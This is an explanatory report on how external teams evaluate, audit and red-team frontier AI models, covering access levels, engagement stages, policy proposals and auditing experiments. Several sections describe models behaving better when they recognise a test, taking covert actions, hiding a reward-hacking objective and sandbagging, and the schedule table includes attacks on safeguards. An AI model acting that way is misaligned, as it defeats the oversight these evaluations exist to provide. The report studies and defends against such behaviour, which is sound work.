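# What external AI audit and red-team teams need from the organisations they examine

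## External teams, hosts and the stages of an engagement

In an external examination of an AI system, people whom the developer does not employ study the developer's models, safeguards or working practices. The organisation under study is the host, and the people who study it, on site or remotely, are the external team. Nearly all of this work is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet requires it, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators. A host can therefore choose whom to admit, what to show them and for how long, and those choices largely determine what a team can find out.

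### Who the teams are

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A prominent one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access from them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology.

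Governments have their own teams, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members.

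Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Accenture, a consulting company, announced an evaluation partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. Another part of Anthropic already had an arrangement with Accenture to promote its tools to businesses. The categories also overlap. METR receives some of its funding from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

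### Evaluation, audit and red-teaming

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do by giving it questions or tasks and analysing the responses. An audit checks a host's claims or practices against stated criteria, and the auditors must be independent of the host. A red team looks for failures by acting as an adversary would. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. An evaluator would measure how well the model solves problems in laboratory protocols. An auditor would check whether the developer's own tests support the claim. A red-teamer would try to get dangerous answers out of the model despite its safeguards.

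These jobs call for different versions of the same model, which hosts can easily overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described its members' practice in August 2025. Someone re-running a host's tests may need a near-identical model and the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum concedes is often hard to achieve. An evaluator measuring the model's underlying abilities may need a version with little safety training. A red team needs realistic safeguards switched on, and a list of known weaknesses from the host saves effort. A host that prepares one model and one account for all external testers is likely to leave some of them without the access they need.

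Early engagements often fell short of an audit. In 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models its staff had studied while the group was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under a non-disclosure agreement, the team had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release decision. The team's access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the team's own examples).

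Formal government access in the United States dates from 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Government testing had begun before then, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted, since the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. METR's pilots and the 2024 memoranda are no longer current. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their deals and three more developers had joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October, METR had staff working inside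 Anthropic.

### Kinds of access

Access is whatever the host lets the team see and do. The terms for it come from software testing, where a "black box" is a program that the tester can run but not inspect. A language model's internals are chiefly its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) matches testing techniques to the access each one needs. The questions in the table illustrate how levels of access differ.

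| Access | What the team can do | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Does the model write attack code when a user asks in any of 500 listed ways? | Is there a phrase, not on the list, that unlocks hidden behaviour? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely is a given harmful answer that rarely turns up in samples? | With probabilities alone: what is the model computing internally when it gives that answer? |
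| White-box | Inspect weights and activations, and fine-tune the model | Does a dangerous skill reappear after a little further training? | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
| Outside-the-box | Read training details, logs, source code and internal documents | Do the host's internal test results match the ones it published? | How does the model respond to an input that no document covers? |

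Black-box testing is weak mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the team has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. A refusal may also come from either the model or a separate filter around it, and a team that sees only the final output cannot study the two separately. Some hosts show the team the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, which can help the team tell a refusal from a real lack of ability.

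*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence of how the particular system under examination behaves in practice, which documents alone cannot provide. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient.

"Grey-box" is the least settled of the terms. Casper and colleagues match fine-tuning to white-box access or something very close to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on the team's own data under grey-box access. A contract that specifies only "grey-box access" leaves open whether the team may fine-tune the model, which METR could not do with GPT-4. It is safer for the contract to list the permitted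 operations.

Hosts limit access because anyone with full access to the weights could copy them, and so copy the whole product. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use even probabilities to work out some details of a model's size and architecture. One compromise is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the team can run any process it likes on the model through an interface that the host controls, but cannot take the weights away.

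### Four forms of engagement

Remote testing requires the least from a host. The host connects the team to the model, and the team runs its tests from its own offices. Pre-release evaluations usually work this way. METR's *Updates* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September. The team learns about the model but not much about the company.

A review of internal documents has the opposite strengths. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR drew on existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The Frontier Model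 Forum points out a limit of this approach: documents record a system's intended design, and the system in operation may differ.

A time-limited visit lets a team try the host's working systems for itself. In 2026, METR staff took part in two three-week exercises on the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

A standing embedded team stays after a particular test ends. Its members, called embedded evaluators, work inside the host with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have worked this way at Anthropic since autumn 2026.

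One engagement can combine several of these forms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on tests of models that several companies shared with METR, information from those companies, public literature and the findings of an embedded red-teaming exercise. It assessed the companies rather than any single model, and METR designed the assessment to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a model release is due.

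### The stages of an engagement

Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies they examine. The sequence below is therefore typical rather than fixed, and small engagements combine several stages.

At first contact, the host has to tell the team what it wants examined and when it plans to release the model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The team has to tell the host who is available, what expertise they have and what ties they have to the host. Such ties are common because the field is small. METR, for example, has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

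After the request, the two sides negotiate a contract. The host offers specific kinds of access for a set period, and the team states its scope, its methods and the minimum it needs to do the work. Charnock and colleagues list the usual instruments as a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and rules of engagement, which set out what the team may do to the host's systems. They also expect shared standards to shorten negotiations. One such standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation, and several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. The contract should also include the right to publish, because a team that raises it after finishing the work has little bargaining power. In a deployment protocol, the two sides settle such terms before anyone needs a team, including how it arrives, works, reports and leaves.

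The security checks come next, and most of the burden falls on the team. The host must state its requirements early enough for the team to meet them, and may screen individuals. The team must show that it can protect confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background and reference checks on new staff, and a rule that most services can be accessed only from approved devices. Staff also use an animal codename for every unreleased model, even when both people in a conversation know which company is meant. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant examines the design of an organisation's security controls. The checks may delay a small non-profit without such measures by weeks. Hosts have some reason to be cautious, since METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. In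 one of them, attackers stole a key to public models, but METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

For the technical set-up, the host supplies the right version of the model, enough capacity to query it, and accounts with only the permissions the work requires. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these accounts expire automatically and that the host log what the external team does. The team brings its harness, the software that gives the model test tasks and tools and records its actions. It often also brings a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running the tests. The team must also keep the results from colleagues who aren't working on the evaluation. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote.

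During the work, the team contributes expert hours. The host should provide people who can answer questions, preferably through one liaison, and a model that does not change halfway through. Charnock and colleagues observe that a team with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Many teams get far less time. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to assess its Astra model; SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit and then received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

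The team then sends the host a draft for fact-checking and redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication. The team should mark which conclusions rest on evidence that the public cannot see, as METR tries to do in its reviews. The host should correct factual errors and ask for specific cuts, with a reason for each. Disputes are hard to avoid at this stage because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky its model is, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters.

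The team publishes its findings where the contract allows it, and some contracts require the host's approval. In a useful report, the team states how much access and time it had and what conflicts of interest remain, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a finding of no problems. The host often publishes its own summary in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, though NPR found that these summaries can give little detail about how the results were obtained. For other researchers to repeat the tests, the host also has to keep the tested version of the model available after newer ones replace it.

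## What written proposals say external teams need

SecureBio got four days with Astra, and METR never saw the final GPT-4, because those were the terms their hosts offered. Between July 2025 and May 2026, several groups tried to replace such case-by-case terms with written lists of what a host should provide. Most of the lists build on a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testing alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Their argument was largely one of principle at the time, and as late as January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external team had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

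The newer documents base their arguments on current practice, other industries and results in developers' own reports. None of them compares what well-equipped and poorly equipped teams find, which would require experiments.

### What the EU Code asks of hosts

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official list of what external teams need. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted when the Code appeared that July, and the safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that it would apply to about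 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for "systemic" risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. A signatory may skip the external test if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. It may also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have sound information security and promise to protect commercial secrets.

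Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams should receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to external ones:

- access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data, test sets and past results;
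- time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results;
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- engineering support, including help in finding software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The host must not store or analyse the team's exchanges with the model without the team's permission, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass the test.

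After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, which the Code defines by five conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not misusing user data. A signatory may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would itself raise the risk. Appendix 3.5 has no such deadline for tests before release. Measure 7.4 leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings but preserves existing confidentiality obligations, so a team that signed a strict non-disclosure agreement gains little from it.

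Most of these duties depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate", which the Code leaves open to interpretation. Its only figure for the length of a test is 20 business days, which it offers without a calculation as an example of what suits most risks and methods. The appendices give no figures for computing power, engineering hours or the number of evaluators. A host and a team could therefore disagree about whether a test for deception requires access to the model's activations. A reporting duty helps a little, because it lets the EU's AI Office compare hosts. Signatories must tell the Office what access and resources their internal and external evaluators had, or have the external evaluators report this themselves.

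### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" access in practical terms. They separate access to the model, information about it and time, because a host can provide plenty of one and little of another. They combine these into three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which they match to the Code's three standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

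| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; versions from several points in training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests; chain of thought; safety filters that the team can switch off | Fine-tuning on the team's own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide training); fine-tuning towards any objective; direct tests of the filters |
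| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; tools; the host's assertions about its own test results; design and performance of safeguards | Tool configurations; sampling settings; detailed descriptions of the host's test methods | Composition of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
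| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, where the release decision depends on the evaluation |

The levels are based on public evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. The paper acknowledges that hosts may give more access in private than public reports reveal, and that others may read the Code differently. It also calls the 20 days a requirement of the Code, but the Code gives that figure only as an example. Even so, 20 days is much longer than the paper found in practice. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

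The labels are less consistent than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues describe the information given at AL1 as "minimal", but it includes the design of the safety filters, which they elsewhere class as "substantial". They also say that a team at AL1 has too little time to re-run tests or design new ones, but they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2, where they say the longer window makes both possible. Using "AL1" in a contract would therefore be as ambiguous as using "grey-box".

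With more access, a team is less likely to miss a dangerous capability and, given time to repeat its tests, less likely to report one that isn't there. But a team that can fine-tune a model and study its filters also learns how to defeat them, and its notes would be valuable to an attacker. Evaluators who move between companies may unintentionally carry know-how with them. The host also has to set up safeguards and oversee the visitors, and a long test can delay a release or end up covering a version that the host has since changed. Charnock and colleagues believe that controlled interfaces, expiring accounts and legal agreements can handle most of these problems, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" of today's developers.

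The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, instead says that assessors should receive only "the minimum information necessary", and should show that they can protect sensitive material before they get any. Its report leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer. For a model far from any danger threshold, it suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough. The Forum's members would be the ones assessed, so they have an interest in keeping that discretion, although they also know best how much a leak would harm them.

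The minimum is fairly easy to set for a team checking a particular claim, but much harder for a team looking for failures nobody has thought of, because neither side knows beforehand which document or model version will matter. The Forum partly accepts this, saying that independent testing with new methods usually takes more hands-on interaction than confirming the host's results.

Hosts can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, so a team that can only collect outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the host also provides word probabilities, the team can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper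 model access can make up for some lost time. But substitution doesn't always work. A black-box team may miss a trigger built into a model even if the host hands over the entire training dataset, and a team with three days can't make use of a thousand pages of documents.

### Four levels of assurance

A correct evaluation of one model can still mislead people about the company that developed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". An auditor might test a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might help with them once software splits the job into small steps. And a secure public interface doesn't protect model weights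 stored on a poorly secured server.

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much auditors can conclude about the whole company. Each level includes the access given at lower levels.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions; chain of thought; raw output scores; a few internal documents | One system shows no glaring problems, if the host's statements are true | Skills that take expert effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
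| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | The host's tests hold up, and it followed its own rules in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | The finding is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
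| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; short-notice inspections; hardware checks | The finding holds even if the host is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable, based on early pilots, and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

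The proposal is based mainly on comparisons with other industries, such as financial auditing, and on a review of current AI assessments. Its confidence labels are expert judgements. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit reaches the wrong conclusion, and the AAL-3 label, "very likely true", has no percentage attached.

AAL-1 and AL1 are easy to confuse, but a host that has agreed to AL1 has not agreed to an AAL-1 audit. AAL-1 includes the model's raw output scores, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, and interviews with key staff about how the company governs itself.

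Brundage and colleagues are more specific than the other proposals about working conditions. They want generous limits on how fast a team can query the model, tools for inspecting logs, and quick answers to follow-up questions. The test environment should protect the host's secrets and prevent the host from watching or influencing the tests. The technology for this is immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which protected hardware keeps each side's material from the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. If a host refuses access without adequate justification, the auditors should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may. Independent mediators would settle access disputes quickly, so that a host could not use them to delay the audit until time ran out.

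### The case for looking inside the model

The 2024 argument for white-box access was largely that testers can't try every input. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Trying more inputs doesn't solve it, because the model may recognise those as tests too.

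Some models write in their chain of thought that they suspect they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether such thoughts changed its behaviour. When the researchers removed them, the rate of covert actions, in which the model secretly breaks its instructions, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons start from different baselines, but in both, o3 took covert actions more often when it was not thinking about being tested.

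A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning. Anthropic checked for this in its Mythos Preview model using tools that read activations. The model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time, while the tools found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. An external team with access only to the chain of thought would have had no direct sign of the unwritten cases. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

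Apollo therefore concludes that external teams need, at minimum, access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. If a host's own evaluators can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, external evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, external teams should have whatever access the internal team relied on, unless the host can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

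The evidence supports some parts of that list better than others. For the o3 experiment, the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow, but they did not need access to its activations. The case for activations rests on the Anthropic results, which the developer's own staff produced using tools that can misread a model. Those results don't show how often an external team would have reached a different overall verdict. Apollo specialises in detecting deception and would use the access it asks for. It wrote the piece with AVERI, Brundage's organisation, and drew partly on a working paper that outsiders cannot yet check.

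The parity rule is the most useful recommendation for anyone drafting an agreement, because it stays current as techniques change. A host knows what its own evaluators used and can hardly call it impractical to give an external team the same access. But if the internal team never looked at activations, the rule gives the external team no claim to them.

### Where the proposals agree, and what they leave without a number

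| Need | Charnock and colleagues | EU Code | Brundage and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Several, including helpful-only, from AL1 | Version with fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Several versions and settings from AAL-1 | Depends on purpose; one with limited safety training may help | Reduced-safeguard versions as a minimum |
| Internals | Probabilities and fine-tuning at AL2; full activations at AL3 | Activations, gradients and raw outputs, as appropriate | Grey-box at AAL-2; white-box at AAL-3 | No list; developers should protect weights | Fine-tuning and activations as a minimum |
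| Documents | Summaries at AL1; full internal reports at AL3 | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets, past results | A few at AAL-1; safety arguments and decision records at AAL-2 | Minimum necessary for the purpose | No separate list |
| Time | At least 20 business days | "At least 20 business days" as an example | Weeks, months or years, by level | Enough for thorough analysis; no figure | No figure |
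| Computing power | No figure | Adequate for long, parallel and repeated runs; no figure | Sufficient for the same; no figure | Notes the cost; no figure | No figure |
| Staff contact | A dedicated liaison | Engineering support; no hours | Interviews, technical support, prompt answers; no hours | Clear channels and continuing dialogue; no hours | No figure |
| Security | Controlled interfaces, expiring accounts, activity logs | Evaluators' own protocols; background checks for access to unreleased weights | Secure environments that the host cannot observe | Proof of readiness before access | Isolated test environments |

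All five proposals would sometimes let a team test a version of the model with weakened safeguards, and all five would protect the host's secrets during the test. They also mostly tie the depth of access to the risk or to the purpose of the test. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote several of the documents. Stephen Casper led the 2024 paper and co-wrote both January 2026 proposals with Aidan Homewood, and Apollo staff are among Brundage's co-authors. The Forum's position is stronger evidence, because the Forum represents the hosts and still accepts that outsiders should sometimes use their own methods on a version with limited safety training.

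The proposals disagree most about access to activations. Apollo considers this access a minimum requirement for any test of whether people could lose control of a model. Charnock and colleagues reserve full access for AL3, the most experimental level, and the Code mentions activations only with the qualifier "as appropriate".

The proposals set a specific minimum only for time. They give no figures for computing power, how many queries a team may run at once, how many hours the host's engineers should set aside, or how quickly those engineers should answer questions. A host could grant everything in AL1 and still make the work impossible by capping queries. The lists are meant for planned assessments, and METR has a separate one for investigating incidents.

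### Illustration: a 20-day test at Access Level 1

The plan below is an illustration with an invented team and workloads. Four people, one of them a cybersecurity specialist, want to know whether a new model can break into computer networks by itself and whether its safeguards would stop a user who asked it to. They bring 50 finished tasks and run each one ten times, for a total of 500 runs a round. A run takes two hours on average, and the host allows 20 at once, so a round takes 50 hours if it continues overnight. The contract, security checks and accounts are ready before day 1.

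| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Log in to every model version; record the version names; check that the chain of thought is visible and the filters switch off |
| 2 | Read the host's documents; send questions to the liaison; write down which results would count as dangerous |
| 3 | Connect the harness and sandbox; run a few easy tasks to expose faults |
| 4 | Fix the faults; try ten tasks on the helpful-only version |
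| 5 | Read the transcripts; separate refusals and software faults from real inability |
| 6 | Start round one on the helpful-only version with filters off |
| 7 | Read transcripts as the runs finish |
| 8 | Finish round one; check the surprising successes and failures |
| 9 | Search the chains of thought for signs that the model recognised the test or held back |
| 10 | Discuss anomalies with the host's engineers; improve the prompts and tools |
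| 11 | Start round two on the same version with the improvements |
| 12 | Prepare attacks on the safeguards while round two runs |
| 13 | Finish round two; compare it with round one |
| 14 | Start round three on the version meant for release, with safeguards on; begin attacking the safeguards by hand |
| 15 | Continue the attacks; vary the ones that nearly worked |
| 16 | Finish round three; repeat the successful attacks to see how reliable they are |
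| 17 | Run ten tasks on two versions from earlier in training; look for an unexplained drop in skill |
| 18 | Re-run whatever failed for technical reasons |
| 19 | Calculate the results; compare them with the host's assertions about its own tests; write the draft |
| 20 | Send the draft to the host for fact-checking; list what the team could not test |

The schedule has one spare day and assumes that the host allows 20 runs at once, a figure that none of the proposals gives. If the host allowed only 5, each round would take 200 hours. Running day and night, the three rounds would take 25 of the 26 calendar days between the first Monday and the last Friday of the 20 business days. The team would have to drop round two, in which it gives the model better prompts and tools, and so would probably underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

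Several questions would take more than 20 days to answer. To find out whether the model helps beginners, the team would have to recruit some, give the model to only part of the group and compare how they do. Building a new set of tasks for this model's particular strengths would use up most of the 20 days, before any testing could start. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the team would need 30,000 runs, which would take 125 days with 20 running at a time.

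Other questions cannot be answered at AL1, however much time the team has. The team cannot fine-tune the model, so it cannot test whether a little more training would bring back a skill that safety training has suppressed. It can detect the model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes about it. It knows which topics the training data covered but cannot search the data for its own test questions. It also has to trust the host's statements about internal results, because the host shares detailed methods only from AL2 and full reports only from AL3.

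The Access Levels cover almost no questions about the company itself. The team in this plan would not learn whether staff already use a more capable model internally, or whether managers followed their own rules when they approved the release. AL1 also gives the team no guaranteed way to confirm that the version it tested is the one the public receives, a check that Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-2.

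## Experiments on access, data and computing power

Researchers can measure how much access helps an audit by planting a fault in a model, giving auditors different resources and seeing who finds it. Because the researchers know the right answer in advance, they can score every attempt, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Anthropic held a contest known as an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so, as they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*,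 Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) connect this result to access, since the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access.

That is suggestive, but only one team lacked the deeper access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so a host deciding which of the two to share can't learn from the game which one mattered.

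People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore had AI agents replay it with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers used more computing power to run many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42% with no change in access. Anthropic has also released an open version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, so that others can test their methods on it.

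Auditors did badly in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their true capabilities. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, though two of the harmless models had odd habits meant to raise false alarms. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations. They classified one model correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and recommended releasing only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. Their activation-based detector would have led to somewhat better predictions, but they did not trust it enough to use it, and it also raised false alarms.

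In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer exposed Cedar as a sandbagger, and similar tests cleared one of the harmless models. But the auditors became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking tasks, because they had no time to fine-tune it on those tasks. Later analysis indicated that this fine-tuning would probably have exposed it.

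This supports giving external teams fine-tuning access, as Apollo Research and Charnock and colleagues recommend. It also shows how easily a team can run out of time to use its access, since the two phases together allowed 48 person-hours per model. Fine-tuning is an imperfect test, because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The scores come from one team and five models, so they are weak evidence of how often other auditors would succeed.

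### How Goyal, Cen and Ho compare resources

Goyal and colleagues vary access, data and computing power separately, which the games did not do. In place of a human auditor they use a probe, a small neural network that they train to carry out one audit task. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a way to score the probe's accuracy.
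2. Define the three resources. Access, ℓ, is how much of the model the probe sees: first the output, then the scores or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting at the output end. Data, n, is the number of queries. Computing power, p, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.
3. Train a probe at every combination of ℓ, n and p on a grid, and score it on cases it has not seen.
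4. Try different probe designs and keep the best score, P(ℓ, n, p).
5. Connect the combinations with equal scores. The result is a level curve, which works like a contour line on a map.

The level curve for a score c is the set of all (ℓ, n, p) for which P(ℓ, n, p) = c. If one curve includes both a point with high access and few queries and a point with low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries and get the same score. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource doesn't raise the score.

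"Computing power" here means only the size of the auditor's analysis tool, so a host can't use it to work out how many computing credits a visiting team will need to run tests.

The researchers applied the method to three tasks, running each combination 64 times with different data and random starting points.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
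| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,186 to 30,000 |
| Score | Average error; 0 is perfect | AUROC | AUROC |

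AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Fairness gaps

A classifier assigns cases to classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between its average predictions for two groups. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps.

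Access helped least in this task. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The small effect of access is expected because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. The main difficulty is sampling error. If an auditor compares the averages of two equal groups of yes-or-no predictions, the standard error can be as high as about 1/√n, where n is the total number of queries. This is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100.

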